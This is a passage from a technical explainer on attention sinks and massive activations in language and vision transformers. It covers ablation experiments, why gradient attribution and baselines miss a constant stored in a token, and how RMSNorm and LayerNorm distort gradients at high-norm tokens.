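The finding that mean ablation is harmless replicated well, but the effect of zeroing varied much more between models. Zeroing raised perplexity into the thousands or higher in six of the 17 models with massive activations, and by a factor of 10 to 25 in three more. In the other eight, perplexity rose by at most 11%. These eight included four of the five models without gated feed-forward blocks, but also four of the 12 with them, so the type of block doesn't fully explain the difference.

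Even "harmless" depends on the text. In Gemma-3-1B, zeroing increased perplexity by 4% on WikiText but by 27% on PG-19, a collection of books.

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would suffer, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse in models whose massive activations rise abruptly in the first few layers, stay constant and then fall abruptly. Falcon-2-11B, which builds up its massive activations in several steps, suffered little harm from zeroing. This may be because zeroing at the layer where massive activations first appear removes only the part of their value built up by then. If later layers add most of the final value, most of it remains. Repeating the intervention after the last increase would test this explanation.

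The pattern has exceptions, such as Gemma-7B, and none of the 18 models is from the Qwen family. The effect of zeroing in Qwen2.5-VL's decoder therefore needs to be measured separately.

### Vision transformers

Zeroing and averaging also have different effects in at least one vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L. Sun and colleagues changed its two largest massive activations at layer 13, where these activations first form, and measured the model's accuracy on ImageNet classification. They reported that accuracy dropped significantly when they set the activations to zero, but negligibly when they replaced them with their mean values.

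They tested register tokens more thoroughly, using DINOv2 models trained with four registers. After every layer, they replaced each register's vector with its average over 10,000 training images, so the registers could no longer carry information about the input image. ImageNet accuracy barely changed. It went from 81.9% to 81.7% in the small model, from 84.8% to 85.0% in the base model and from 86.3% to 86.2% in the large one, and stayed at 87.0% in the largest.

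The classifiers that Darcet and colleagues trained could not show whether a network uses the global information in such tokens. Mean ablation tests this directly, and on this task the registers' image-specific content hardly mattered. The experiment covers only one task, though, and registers could still matter for tasks that depend on individual patches, such as finding objects. The result also comes from models that learned to use registers during training, so the high-norm patches of a model without registers may behave differently.

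### Where the attention goes

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when a sink is removed, other tokens receive the attention it used to get. Fan and colleagues measured this in one example with LLaVA-1.5-7B. They removed the visual sinks in an image, which together had received 0.0534 of the attention. The sinks among the text tokens of the system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start of the input) gained 0.0505, or 95% of the freed attention. The removal happened before the first layer according to the paper's text, but in the third layer according to a figure caption.

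Removing a token scales up all the other attention weights in a head by the same factor, as long as their scores stay the same. If the text sinks already held 95% of the remaining attention, they would gain 95% of the freed attention, so this shift doesn't require a special compensating mechanism. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports the same shift in its averages for the same model, which makes it less likely that the single example was unusual.

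When attention shifts from a visual sink to a text sink, the head's output may change very little, because text sinks also have small value vectors. Even if the measured effect is small, the visual sink may have been doing something useful that the text sinks could do equally well. Removing only the visual sinks can't show this.

### What removal does to accuracy in multimodal models

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* deleted sinks from the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B's decoder and tested the model on 12 benchmarks. The average score was 52.7 with all tokens, 52.7 without the decoder sinks, 52.8 without the encoder sinks and 52.8 without either. No task group (general questions, reading text, locating objects or avoiding hallucinations) lost more than 0.2 points. The average was also 52.8 when the decoder sinks stayed in the input but skipped the feed-forward block that produces their massive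 activations.

In the paper's control experiment, deleting randomly chosen tokens from the more informative part of the image lowered the average to 50.1. But this removed about 30% of all visual tokens, whereas the sinks make up roughly 10%. The control shows that the benchmark scores are sensitive to a loss of visual information, but not how much they would drop if the number of ordinary tokens removed matched the number of sinks.

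These results may be compatible with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B, the model from which LLaVA's decoder descends, because the experiments removed different sinks. Sun and colleagues zeroed the massive activations on the starting token and the first full stop or line break together, whereas removing visual sinks leaves the text sinks intact. If either of two sinks is enough on its own, removing one has almost no effect, even though removing both would be disastrous. An attribution score near zero for the visual sink is then correct for that single removal, but it doesn't measure what sinks do as a group.

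The timing of the deletion explains another apparent conflict. CLIP needs its massive activations at layer 13, yet LLaVA does well without the sink tokens that CLIP produces. By the time these tokens reach the decoder, the other patches have already attended to them inside the encoder, so deleting them at that point measures only their direct effect on the decoder. Measuring their total effect on an answer requires intervening inside the encoder.

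*To Sink or Not to Sink* found that the effect of encoder sinks depends on the question. The study used GPT-4o to rate 600 image-question pairs on how complex the image was and how much the question depended on the whole scene. It then gave the decoder either the encoder sinks alone or all the other visual tokens. With only the few sink tokens, the model did well on questions that called for a general impression of a simple image. On detailed questions about complex images, it did better without the sinks.

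Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's tokens help explain this. They identified an image's brightness correctly 65.3% of the time from sink tokens and 36.1% of the time from other tokens. For the quadrant containing the main object, accuracy was 31.0% from sink tokens and 29.5% from other tokens, with 25% expected from guessing. The sinks therefore carry information about the scene as a whole but little about where things are.

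The two papers interpret the encoder sinks differently, one as redundant placeholders and the other as useful summaries, but their measurements are compatible. Giving the decoder only the sinks tests whether they are sufficient for an answer, while deleting them tests whether they are necessary. If hundreds of other tokens also show that the picture contains a cat, the sinks can be sufficient without being necessary. An average over 12 benchmarks could also hide a gain on detailed questions and a loss on general ones. To resolve this, researchers would need to delete the sinks and report results by question type, with confidence intervals. *To Sink or Not to Sink* also cites *See What You Are Told*, where masking visual sinks had little effect, but warns that that work may have mixed encoder and decoder sinks.

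### Separating information from attention

Fan and colleagues distinguished the loss of visual information from the disturbance caused by freed attention. They first prevented text tokens from attending to any of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 visual tokens in the first two layers. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 61.95% to 57.41%. They then let the text tokens attend to a single visual token, which received all the attention previously given to the 576. Accuracy returned to 61.98%. The choice of token made little difference, as four tokens from different positions gave between 61.55% and 61.98%.

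One arbitrary patch can't replace the content of a whole image, so the loss in the first experiment must have come mostly from redirecting attention to text tokens, not from missing image details. The effect was concentrated in the first layer. Blocking all visual tokens there lowered the average score across four benchmarks and two LLaVA sizes from 72.6 to 65.2, while blocking them in layers 2 to 7 lowered it only to 72.1. Visual and text tokens have very different value vectors in the first layer, which may be why text sinks can't substitute for visual ones until later layers.

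In layers 9 to 15, the same comparison had the opposite outcome. Blocking all visual tokens reduced GQA accuracy to 51.73%, and directing their attention to one token reduced it further, to 49.42%. Keeping the total attention constant no longer helped, so these layers must have been using information from particular patches.

The effect of masking the most-attended tokens also changes with depth. When Fan and colleagues masked the top 10% in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA accuracy stayed at 62.0%. In InternVL2.5-8B, which uses a different encoder and decoder, accuracy fell only from 63.6% to 63.2%. Masking the top 10% in layers 9 to 15 of LLaVA-1.5-7B reduced accuracy from 61.95% to 54.09%, while masking the bottom 10% left it at 61.93%. High attention is therefore a poor guide to a token's importance in early layers and a better one in middle layers. The top 10% is almost 60 tokens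 and includes ordinary patches as well as sinks, so these figures don't measure the effect of sinks alone.

### Why the output changes

An intervention can change the output for three possible reasons. The model may have lost information about the particular input, it may have lost a constant that its computation depends on, or the intervention may have created an internal state that never occurred in training, causing the later layers to respond erratically.

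Mean ablation over sink tokens isolates the effect of losing information fairly well, because it preserves the constant and produces a vector close to those the model normally receives. It caused almost no harm in any of the language models, in CLIP or in the DINOv2 registers. If zeroing the same activations does cause harm, the reason must be either the loss of the constant or a vector unlike those the model normally receives.

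In Gemma-7B, zeroing raised WikiText perplexity to 2.76 × 10²⁴. Assigning equal probability to every token in Gemma's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 256,000, so the damaged model must be confidently predicting wrong tokens. This suggests that the later layers are malfunctioning on unfamiliar input, though a missing constant could also have started the failure. The perplexity figure is therefore a poor measure of how much the sink contributes in normal use.

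Shrinking the massive activation gradually would provide better evidence than zeroing it in one step. If the output deteriorates steadily as the activation moves away from its average, the model depends on the activation's size. If the output doesn't change until the activation is far outside its normal range, the collapse has more to do with putting the model in an unfamiliar state. The same measurements would show how far the activation can change before the gradient stops predicting the effect on the output.

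The table below lists the interventions. In the rows on blocking, α is the sink's attention weight.

| Intervention | What it measures | Typical size of effect | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the massive coordinates | Whether later layers need these large values | From nothing to complete collapse in language models; a significant drop in accuracy in CLIP ViT-L | To find out whether a massive activation matters at all, together with mean ablation |
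| Zero the whole vector | The need for the large values and the token's other content, with the token still in the sequence | Uncertain, because the zeroed token can still draw attention | To check an attribution score calculated for a zero baseline |
| Mean ablation over sink tokens | Whether the part that varies between inputs matters | Almost none in language models; at most 0.2 points on ImageNet for DINOv2 registers | To find out whether the token provides information about the input |
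| Resample from a sink in another image | Whether the difference between two inputs matters | Probably small where mean ablation is harmless | To compare two specific images |
| Delete the token | Whether the model can do without it | About 0.1 points on average for visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B | To decide which tokens a model can drop |
| Block attention without renormalizing | What the token's value vector adds to a head's output | Proportional to α and the value vector, so usually small for sinks | To isolate what the token contributes directly |
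| Block attention and renormalize | The direct contribution plus the effect of the freed attention | Can be large when α is close to 1, even if the value vector is zero | To find out in which layers other tokens rely on the sink |

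## Why can gradient attribution miss a token that acts as a constant bias?

Replacing massive activations with their mean barely affects the model, while setting them to zero can severely damage its performance, so they act like a constant on which the model depends. Gradient attribution can give the token that holds this constant a score near zero. That score is correct when comparing two inputs that share the constant, because the constant doesn't contribute to the difference between them. It is an error when estimating the effect of removing the constant, which can be large.

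### A bias stored in a token

A bias is usually a learned parameter, but in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues argue that attention layers also build one out of sink tokens. They split the attention output for token i into two sums:

oᵢ = Σ(j in C) αᵢⱼ vⱼ + Σ(j not in C) αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here C is the set of tokens with massive activations. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", for example, C contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum is the contribution that hardly varied between tokens or texts in LLaMA2-7B.

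If a model needs a constant and has no parameter for it, supplying one should make massive activations unnecessary. The team tested this on GPT-2, a text-only model, by adding an extra key k′ and an extra value v′ to every head. Both are learned parameters that belong to no token. The head's output becomes

oᵢ = (Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) vⱼ + exp(sᵢ′) v′) / (Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢ′)), where sᵢ′ = qᵢ · k′ / √d_head

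After 50,000 training steps on about 2 billion tokens, this model had no massive activations, and it predicted text as well as a standard GPT-2 trained the same way. A third model, with a learned sink token at the start of every sequence, performed equally well but still had massive activations.

The original measurements show that, with the explicit bias, most of the attention went to k′, even in the first layer. So the sink moved from a token to a parameter, although Su and colleagues conclude in their survey that the bias eliminated attention sinks too.

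Three other designs failed to remove the massive activations. One fixed k′ and v′ at zero, one added a learned term to the attention scores, and one added a constant vector v′ to the head's output, outside the softmax. The third design failed even though it supplies a constant, so the model must get more than a constant from its sinks. In the design that worked, each query determines how much weight the fixed vector v′ receives. All these results come from a small GPT-2, because the team lacked the computing power to train larger models.

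*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rival account that fits this detail. Suppose that a head has one sink with value v and that token i gives it the weight αᵢ. The output is then

oᵢ = αᵢ v + (1 − αᵢ) uᵢ

where uᵢ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The paper reports that the weight on such tokens ranges from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens, and that their value vectors are unusually small. If v is close to zero, the sink's main effect is to multiply the ordinary content uᵢ by 1 − αᵢ, which is 0.8 at one end of this range and 0.05 at the other. The paper therefore describes these outliers as scaling factors that depend on context, not as fixed biases.

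The two accounts agree that the sink's own vector hardly changes between inputs. Sun and colleagues likewise describe these vectors as "implicit parameters" of the model in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The two accounts disagree about whether the sink's effect on other tokens is equally constant.

For vision transformers, the evidence comes from replacing tokens with their averages, as in the DINOv2 register experiment. Sun and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment on MAE, whose pretraining adds a dummy token without image content. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 82.6%, 85.5% and 86.7% in the base, large and huge models. The base and large models have no massive activations, so a token can be dispensable or constant without one. They did not train a vision transformer with explicit key and value biases.

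### Two reasons for a score near zero

An invented example separates the correct zero from the error. Suppose that an output score depends on a sink's massive coordinate a as follows:

M(a) = 6(1 − e^(−a/500))

This curve is steep near zero and almost flat at the activation's normal values. In the original image, a is 2,500, the score is 5.96 and the slope is 0.000081. In a second image, the corresponding sink has a value of 2,490. For comparison, one coordinate of an ordinary token adds 0.6 to the score per unit. Its value is 0.5 in the original image and −0.5 in the second.

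| Intervention | Change δ | Gradient estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the sink its value from the second image | −10 | −0.0008 | −0.0008 |
| Set the sink to zero | −2,500 | −0.20 | −5.96 |
| Give the ordinary token its value from the second image | −1 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Set the ordinary token to zero | −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The estimate is correct when the sink takes its value from the second image. Activation patching gives the same answer, because the sink does not explain the difference between the two images' scores. The model may still need the sink to process either image.

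The estimated effect of setting the sink to zero is about 30 times too small. The estimates also rank the ordinary token above the sink (0.30 against 0.20), although zeroing the sink has 20 times the effect of zeroing the ordinary token. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a more extreme example. Its function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 to 1 and is flat beyond x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero, although setting x to zero changes the output by 1.

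A researcher can often tell the two situations apart without an exact test. The calculation already includes the change δ, and a δ that is tiny compared with the activation suggests a lack of difference. If δ is large, the researcher can check the estimate by taking a second gradient at the replacement value. In the example, the two gradients give estimates of −0.00081 and −0.00082 when the sink takes its value from the second image, but −0.20 and −30 when it goes to zero. When the estimates disagree that much, neither is reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a curve can be flat at both ends and steep in between.

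Gradient attribution can also miss a visual sink's effect when a researcher resamples from the same position in another image, because this usually replaces the sink with an ordinary patch and so makes δ large.

LLaMA2-7B collapsed when Sun and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, which proves that the exact effect can be enormous. They did not compute attribution scores, so it is unknown whether the gradient would have missed this effect. The main reason to expect a low estimate is that normalization removes most of the gradient along a high-norm vector's own direction.

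### How attribution methods account for biases

Even in a linear model f(x) = w · x + b, multiplying the gradient by the input gives w · x, which leaves out the constant b. An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output for a chosen reference input.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that a map with one score per input can't, in general, be complete and also depend only on the model's local linear behaviour. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and one bias, so D scores can't represent the bias as well as the weights. The problem is worse in a deep network, because every neuron can have its own bias and the network's response to that bias changes with the input.

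Their solution, FullGrad, gives scores to the biases as well. For a network with ReLU activations and bias parameters b,

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

The first term multiplies each input by its gradient, and the second does the same for each bias. Srinivas and Fleuret applied this to a function of the same form as the flat one above, f(x) = a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1. At x = 2, the bias a scores 1, while the input and the bias b score 0. These scores add up to the output of 1, and FullGrad computes them without a reference input.

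For smooth activation functions, the two gradient terms no longer add up to the output. Srinivas and Fleuret assign the remainder to the function's "implicit bias", their term for anything the input gradient does not account for, including the running averages in batch normalization. Sun and colleagues instead use the phrase for the contribution of sink tokens to attention.

FullGrad's list of biases contains parameters, so it omits a bias that a model stores in a token as a massive activation, which the network computes from its input. In the example, the gradient multiplied by the activation accounts for 0.20 of the score of 5.96. The other 5.76 becomes a remainder of the curve M. The total is correct, but no entry shows that the result depends on the value the sink supplied.

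In the GPT-2 model with explicit biases, by contrast, v′ is a parameter and would have its own entry. Register tokens and the beginning-of-sequence token are intermediate cases because they start from learned vectors. A researcher could add these vectors to the list, but the gradient would still have to pass through the same flat regions. A visual sink starts as an image patch, so it has no such vector to add.

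Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad only on convolutional networks. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) point out in *LibraGrad* that attention, gated activations and normalization in transformers all keep FullGrad's equation from holding, even when it includes every bias parameter.

### How the baseline assigns the credit

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, achieves completeness by measuring everything against a reference input, or baseline. A researcher can apply it to internal activations too. For an activation vector a and baseline a′, coordinate k receives

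IGₖ = (aₖ − a′ₖ) ∫₀¹ ∂M(a′ + t(a − a′))/∂aₖ dt

The integral averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual activation. By completeness, the scores add up to M(a) − M(a′). Only one coordinate changes in the example, so the sink's score equals this whole difference. It is 5.96 with a baseline of zero, and 0.0008 if the baseline is the average over sink tokens, say 2,490. Both scores are exact, but only the first includes the constant, because the average baseline subtracts it.

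An average over all images at the same patch position keeps almost all of the constant in the score. If that position holds a sink in 2% of images, as in the earlier mean-ablation example, the average is about 50 and the sink's score is 5.39.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a study of the image classifier Inception V4, explains why no baseline is neutral. Any input that equals its baseline gets a score of zero. If a medical model uses zero as the baseline for blood sugar, a patient's blood sugar of zero gets a score of zero, even though it would be fatal. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get a score of zero even when they make up the object. Likewise, a sink gets a score of zero when the baseline is its own average.

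The article also considers averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from a distribution. This avoids relying on a single arbitrary value, but someone still has to choose the distribution. In the example, drawing baselines from other sinks gives a score near zero, while drawing them from the same patch position across images gives about 5.84.

An image baseline affects sinks less directly, because the network also processes the baseline image and may form sinks in it. If the network produces the same constant in both images, the constant cancels out of M(a) − M(a′), and no patch gets credit for it. All patches in a blank image are redundant, and redundant patches tend to become sinks in DINOv2. A researcher would therefore have to check where sinks form in the blank image before interpreting the scores.

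According to the article, a blurred baseline favours fine detail because blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. High-norm patches often lie in uniform areas, so their pixels would tend to receive low scores whatever the network does with the resulting tokens.

The choice of baseline can unintentionally exclude text sinks from the analysis. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a translation system, their baseline set the embeddings of all tokens to zero except the start and end markers. The markers were then identical in the input and the baseline, so they could receive no attribution. That system was not a transformer, but the same choice in a multimodal decoder would always give a score of zero to the beginning-of-sequence token, the decoder's strongest sink. Any baseline that changes only the image would also give that token a score of zero.

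### Should a constant receive credit?

The argument against giving such a token credit is that where a model stores a constant can be arbitrary. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) started from a neuron that computes w · x + b. Adding a constant vector m to every input and subtracting w · m from the bias leaves the neuron's output unchanged. They built two such networks to classify handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The networks differed only in their first-layer biases, and their gradients and predictions were identical.

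Yet multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps for the two networks, and so did integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Using a black image as the baseline fixed integrated gradients for this shift, because black shifted with the other pixel values. But when the constant was a checkerboard pattern, the pattern appeared in the maps for every integrated-gradients baseline that Kindermans and colleagues tried. They concluded that an attribution method should not respond to a change that makes no difference to the model.

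By this reasoning, a sink's constant belongs with the model's parameters. It is present for every image, so it can't explain why the model answered "cat" for one image and "dog" for another. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer scoring parameters to choosing a baseline, which leads to a similar conclusion.

One argument for giving a constant token credit rests on a principle that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score. With zero as the baseline, a massive activation meets this condition whenever zeroing it changes the output. Credit also has a practical use, because someone who wants to remove tokens or store their values with less precision needs to know if the model will fail without a particular token, even one whose value never varies.

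The argument that the constant's location is arbitrary is also weaker for sinks than for pixel values. Kindermans and colleagues could move their constant into a bias without changing the network's behaviour, but Sun and colleagues had to train a new model to move theirs, and adding a plain constant to the attention output did not work. In a trained model, the constant sits in a token, and deleting or overwriting that token affects the model's behaviour.

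The choice of baseline therefore depends on the purpose of the analysis. To explain why two images lead to different answers, a researcher should use an average over sink tokens as the baseline, which subtracts the constant. To find out what the model relies on, the researcher should use zero or another state without the constant, so that the attribution includes the constant's contribution.

If sinks act as scaling factors, neither baseline captures their full effect. In the formula oᵢ = αᵢ v + (1 − αᵢ) uᵢ, the weight αᵢ varies with the input and depends on the attending token. With uᵢ held fixed, the derivative of the output with respect to αᵢ is v − uᵢ, which is about −uᵢ when v is close to zero. To detect this effect, a researcher has to attribute the output to the attention weight as well as to the sink token.

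## How do normalization layers distort the gradient at a high-norm token?

Every block of a pre-norm transformer receives a rescaled copy of a token's hidden vector. A small change to a high-norm token barely alters this copy, so the gradient is correctly small. But replacing the token with an ordinary one can point the copy in a completely new direction. The gradient doesn't reflect this change, and its error grows with the difference in length between the two vectors.

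### The slope of RMSNorm

Let x be a hidden vector with d coordinates, and let r = ‖x‖/√d be its root mean square. Without learned scaling factors, RMSNorm returns y = x/r. A change in coordinate xⱼ affects yⱼ directly, and it affects every coordinate of y by changing r, at the rate ∂r/∂xⱼ = xⱼ/(d r). The quotient rule gives

∂yₖ/∂xⱼ = 1[k = j]/r − xₖxⱼ/(d r³)

where 1[k = j] equals 1 if k = j and 0 otherwise. Because d r² = ‖x‖², the matrix of all these slopes, called the Jacobian, is

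J = (1/r)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

where I is the identity matrix. The factor 1/r makes the gradient inversely proportional to the length of the vector, so a token that is 100 times longer passes back a gradient 100 times smaller. The bracket removes whatever part of a change lies along x itself.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) derives the same matrix with two details from real models. Learned scaling factors multiply its rows, and a small constant ε inside the square root keeps r above zero. With ε, the slope along x is ε/r² times the slope in other directions instead of exactly zero, which is negligible for a long vector.

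The gradient has no component along x. This is correct when x is only multiplied by a positive number, since doubling x leaves y unchanged, but it is wrong for zero ablation. In that case δ = −x and Jδ = 0, so the gradient estimate of the change in y is zero, while the length of y actually falls from √d to zero. This error occurs at every token, whatever its norm.

For LayerNorm, let x̃ be the vector minus its average coordinate, σ the root mean square of x̃ and **1** a vector of ones. The Jacobian is

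J = (1/σ)(I − **11**ᵀ/d − x̃x̃ᵀ/‖x̃‖²)

LayerNorm therefore also ignores a change that shifts all coordinates equally. Otherwise it behaves like RMSNorm.

For a general replacement of x by z, the change is δ = z − x. Since Jx = 0, the estimated change in the normalized vector is

Jδ = Jz = √d · z⊥/‖x‖

where z⊥ is the part of z perpendicular to x. The exact change is √d(z/‖z‖ − x/‖x‖). The estimate divides the replacement by the length of the old vector, while the model divides it by its own length.

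### A vector with two coordinates

Suppose x = (100, 1), where the first coordinate represents a massive activation, and an intervention replaces x with (1, 1). For the original x, r = √(10,001/2) ≈ 70.71, and the normalized vector is about (1.414, 0.0141). For (1, 1), r = 1 and the normalized vector is (1, 1). The intervention doesn't change the second coordinate of x, but that coordinate's normalized value rises by 0.986 because r is smaller.

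Only the first coordinate changes, by −99. At x, the slope of the second normalized coordinate with respect to the first original coordinate is

−(1/70.71) × (100 × 1)/10,001 = −0.0001414

Multiplying by −99 gives 0.0140, about 70 times too little.

For the reverse change, from (1, 1) to (100, 1), the slope of the second normalized coordinate with respect to the first input is −(1/1) × 1/2 = −0.5 at the starting point. Multiplying this by the input change of +99 gives an estimate of −49.5, about 50 times as large as the true change of −0.986. The first normalized coordinate shows the same pattern with bigger errors.

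| Replacement | Normalized coordinate | True change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1) → (1, 1) | First | −0.414 | −0.00014 |
| (100, 1) → (1, 1) | Second | +0.986 | +0.0140 |
| (1, 1) → (100, 1) | First | +0.414 | +49.5 |
| (1, 1) → (100, 1) | Second | −0.986 | −49.5 |

Because of normalization, a gradient estimate computed in the run with the high-norm token tends to miss the change in the normalized vector, while an estimate computed in the run without the token tends to exaggerate that change. One possible correction is to add a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

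Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, an analysis of attribution patching in text-only models, describe the geometry. Normalization projects every vector onto a sphere. The gradient instead projects it onto the flat plane that touches the sphere at the original vector. Near that point the plane and the sphere almost coincide. Let the original vector be (1, 0), on a sphere of radius 1, and let the replacement be (x, y). The estimated result is then (1, y), and its distance from the true result is

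error = √(2 + y² − 2(x + y²)/√(x² + y²))

If the replacement is (0, 1), which has the same length as the original (1, 0) but is perpendicular to it, the estimated result is (1, 1). The error is 1 because the estimate adds the new direction without removing the old one. If the replacement is (0, 0.01), as when an ordinary vector replaces one 100 times longer, the estimated result is (1, 0.01), almost the original vector. The true result is still (0, 1), so the error rises to 1.41.

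### How large the error is at realistic norms

The same formulas apply to vectors of realistic size, such as those in the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, where the sink has a length of about 2,000 and the ordinary vector 12.8. If the two are perpendicular, replacing the sink with the ordinary vector changes the normalized vector by 90.5. The gradient at the sink predicts a change of 0.41, which is about 220 times too small. For the reverse replacement, the gradient at the ordinary vector predicts 10,000, which is about 110 times too large.

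The distortion should be milder in the largest DINOv2 model, where high-norm tokens are only about ten times as long as ordinary ones at the output. At that ratio, if the two vectors are perpendicular, gradient estimates of the change in the normalized vector are about 14 times too small in one direction and 7 times too large in the other. The error in the output score also depends on how the next block processes that change.

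Normalization distorts the gradient estimate little when one sink is replaced with another. The two vectors are nearly parallel, so the estimate is off by a factor of roughly the ratio of their lengths. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation varies between texts by about 6% of its average, so normalization would typically add an error of only several percent. This supports using the gradient to compare two inputs that share the same constant massive activation.

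Moving the expansion point to the zero vector doesn't fix the gradient estimate for zero ablation, because it replaces an estimate of zero with one that is far too large. At the zero vector, only ε keeps the denominator above zero. With ε = 0.00001, the value Chen and colleagues used in the models they trained, r is 0.0032 and the slope is 316. If a single coordinate of 2,000 is restored, the gradient predicts a normalized value of about 632,000, but RMSNorm with 4,096 coordinates and no learned scaling can't return a value above 64.

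### What the residual path changes

The residual path goes around the normalization. In a block that computes h′ = h + F(Norm(h)), a change in h reaches h′ unaltered by simple addition, and also through F. The gradient follows the same two routes backward:

∇ₕM = ∇ₕ′M + Jᵀĝ

Here ĝ is the gradient with respect to the normalized vector that is the input to F. The Jacobian shrinks only the second term, while the gradient from later layers, ∇ₕ′M, passes through unchanged regardless of h's norm.

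The residual connection only delays normalization, because each later block and the output layer normalize the stream before using it. The gradient through a block depends on the vector's norm when it enters that block. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* locates the blocks that write and cancel a massive activation. Every block between them receives a vector with a very large norm and so contributes a small gradient. After the cancellation, the token's norm and the slope of the normalization return to ordinary values.

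This can produce an overestimate even when the researcher takes the gradient in the original run. In the text-only Llama 2 7B, block 62 of 64 cancels the massive activations, and one attention block still takes the result as input. Suppose a researcher zeroes a massive coordinate of 2,000 halfway through the network. Block 62 uses the same kind of quadratic amplifier as the block that wrote the value, and without the massive activation, its input no longer points in the direction that triggers the amplifier. Block 62 would therefore probably not write −2,000.

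The gradient does not capture this response. The zeroed coordinate lies almost entirely along the vector's own direction, and normalization removes small changes in that direction before they reach block 62. The linear estimate is therefore calculated as if block 62 still wrote −2,000, which sends the last attention block a large negative value that would not exist in the real experiment. Since the slope there is ordinary, the estimate could be far too large. This error follows from the architecture and the formulas, but Sun and colleagues did not measure attributions, so its practical importance is unknown. It would not arise in the same way in DINOv2, whose high norms persist to the output.

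### Gradient sinks in language models

At sinks, the gradient is unusually large before it passes back through the normalization, so the factor 1/r does not necessarily make it tiny at the hidden vector. Chen and colleagues measured the gradient of the training loss with respect to the normalized input of each attention block. They did this in four pretrained text-only models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B) and in smaller Llama-type models that they trained themselves. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average of the next 31 tokens' gradients. They call a token with such a large gradient a gradient sink.

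Attention explains most of the concentration. The gradient returns from token t to sink s with the same weight αₜₛ that the sink's value vₛ had on the way forward:

∇L(vₛ) = Σₜ αₜₛ gₜ

where L is the loss and gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. The sum runs over all tokens that attend to s. If 2,000 tokens each give the sink half their attention, the weights add up to 1,000, compared with an average of about 1 per token. The sink's gradient becomes very large if the vectors gₜ share a common direction, and less so if they cancel.

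The measurements are consistent with this account. The first token's gradient had a sharp peak in its value vector and a smaller one in its key. Its query gradient was exactly zero because its attention weight on itself is 1 regardless of its query.

Chen and colleagues then measured how backpropagating through RMSNorm changes the gradient's length. They divided the length on the residual-stream side by the length on the normalized side. This ratio fell steadily as the activation norm rose, as the factor 1/r predicts. The strongest gradients were also compressed the most. Adding the compressed branch gradient to the residual-path gradient usually changed the length of the residual-path gradient very little.

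For example, if a sink's gradient is 50 times the usual size after normalization and its vector is 200 times as long as usual, the gradient that reaches the residual stream through this branch is only about a quarter of the usual size. A map of gradient lengths would therefore highlight the sink if a researcher calculated it on normalized vectors, but could show nothing unusual if calculated on the residual stream.

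Chen and colleagues interpret massive activations as a response to this pressure during training, because a long vector keeps an oversized gradient from reaching earlier layers. They tested V-scale, a change to the value path that weakens the gradient there, and found that massive activations shrank while attention sinks remained, which supports their interpretation. The compression affects attribution in a trained model even if this explanation of its origin is wrong.

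The ratio of 10 to 100 may not apply to a typical attribution, for two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues added up the gradients at each position over a batch of 512 sequences before measuring the length of the sum. Gradients from unrelated words in the same position can partly cancel, while those from a nearly constant sink are more likely to reinforce each other. Second, the training loss includes a prediction at every position, so gradients from many tokens add up at the sink. An attribution score often concerns a single answer token, and in the last attention layer only that token sends a gradient to the sink.

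### Vision encoders and visual tokens

All these measurements come from causal language models, and Chen and colleagues list multimodal transformers among the cases they did not test. The same normalization formula applies in a vision encoder, but how concentrated the gradients are depends on which tokens can attend to the sink and which outputs the score uses.

Because attention in a vision encoder is bidirectional, a sink patch's value gradient sums contributions from all tokens in the image, not just later ones. This is little different from a language model's first token, which every later token can also attend to. The number of tokens matters more, since a 257-token image, for instance, has far fewer gradients to add up at the sink than a 2,048-token text.

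Bidirectional attention also allows the sink patch's attention weights to change, so its query gradient need not be zero as it is for a language model's first token. The sink can also keep collecting information from other patches in later layers. If an ordinary patch adds a small amount to a very long sink vector, the normalized sink hardly changes. The gradient correctly assigns that route a small effect, because the model itself compresses the patch's contribution.

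The strength of a gradient sink may depend more on which encoder outputs the model uses than on the attention mask. If a classifier uses only [CLS], a sink patch receives gradient only from [CLS] in the last attention layer. LLaVA uses the patch vectors themselves, so many patches can send gradients back to the same sink. The same encoder could therefore have gradient sinks of very different strength in the two cases.

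Researchers looking for gradient sinks in an encoder should first identify the high-norm patches in each image, because averaging by position, as Chen and colleagues could do for the first token, would mix sinks with ordinary patches. In a multimodal decoder, the mask is causal again, and the text sink at the start resembles the cases they measured. A visual sink comes later in the sequence and can receive gradients only from itself and the tokens after it.

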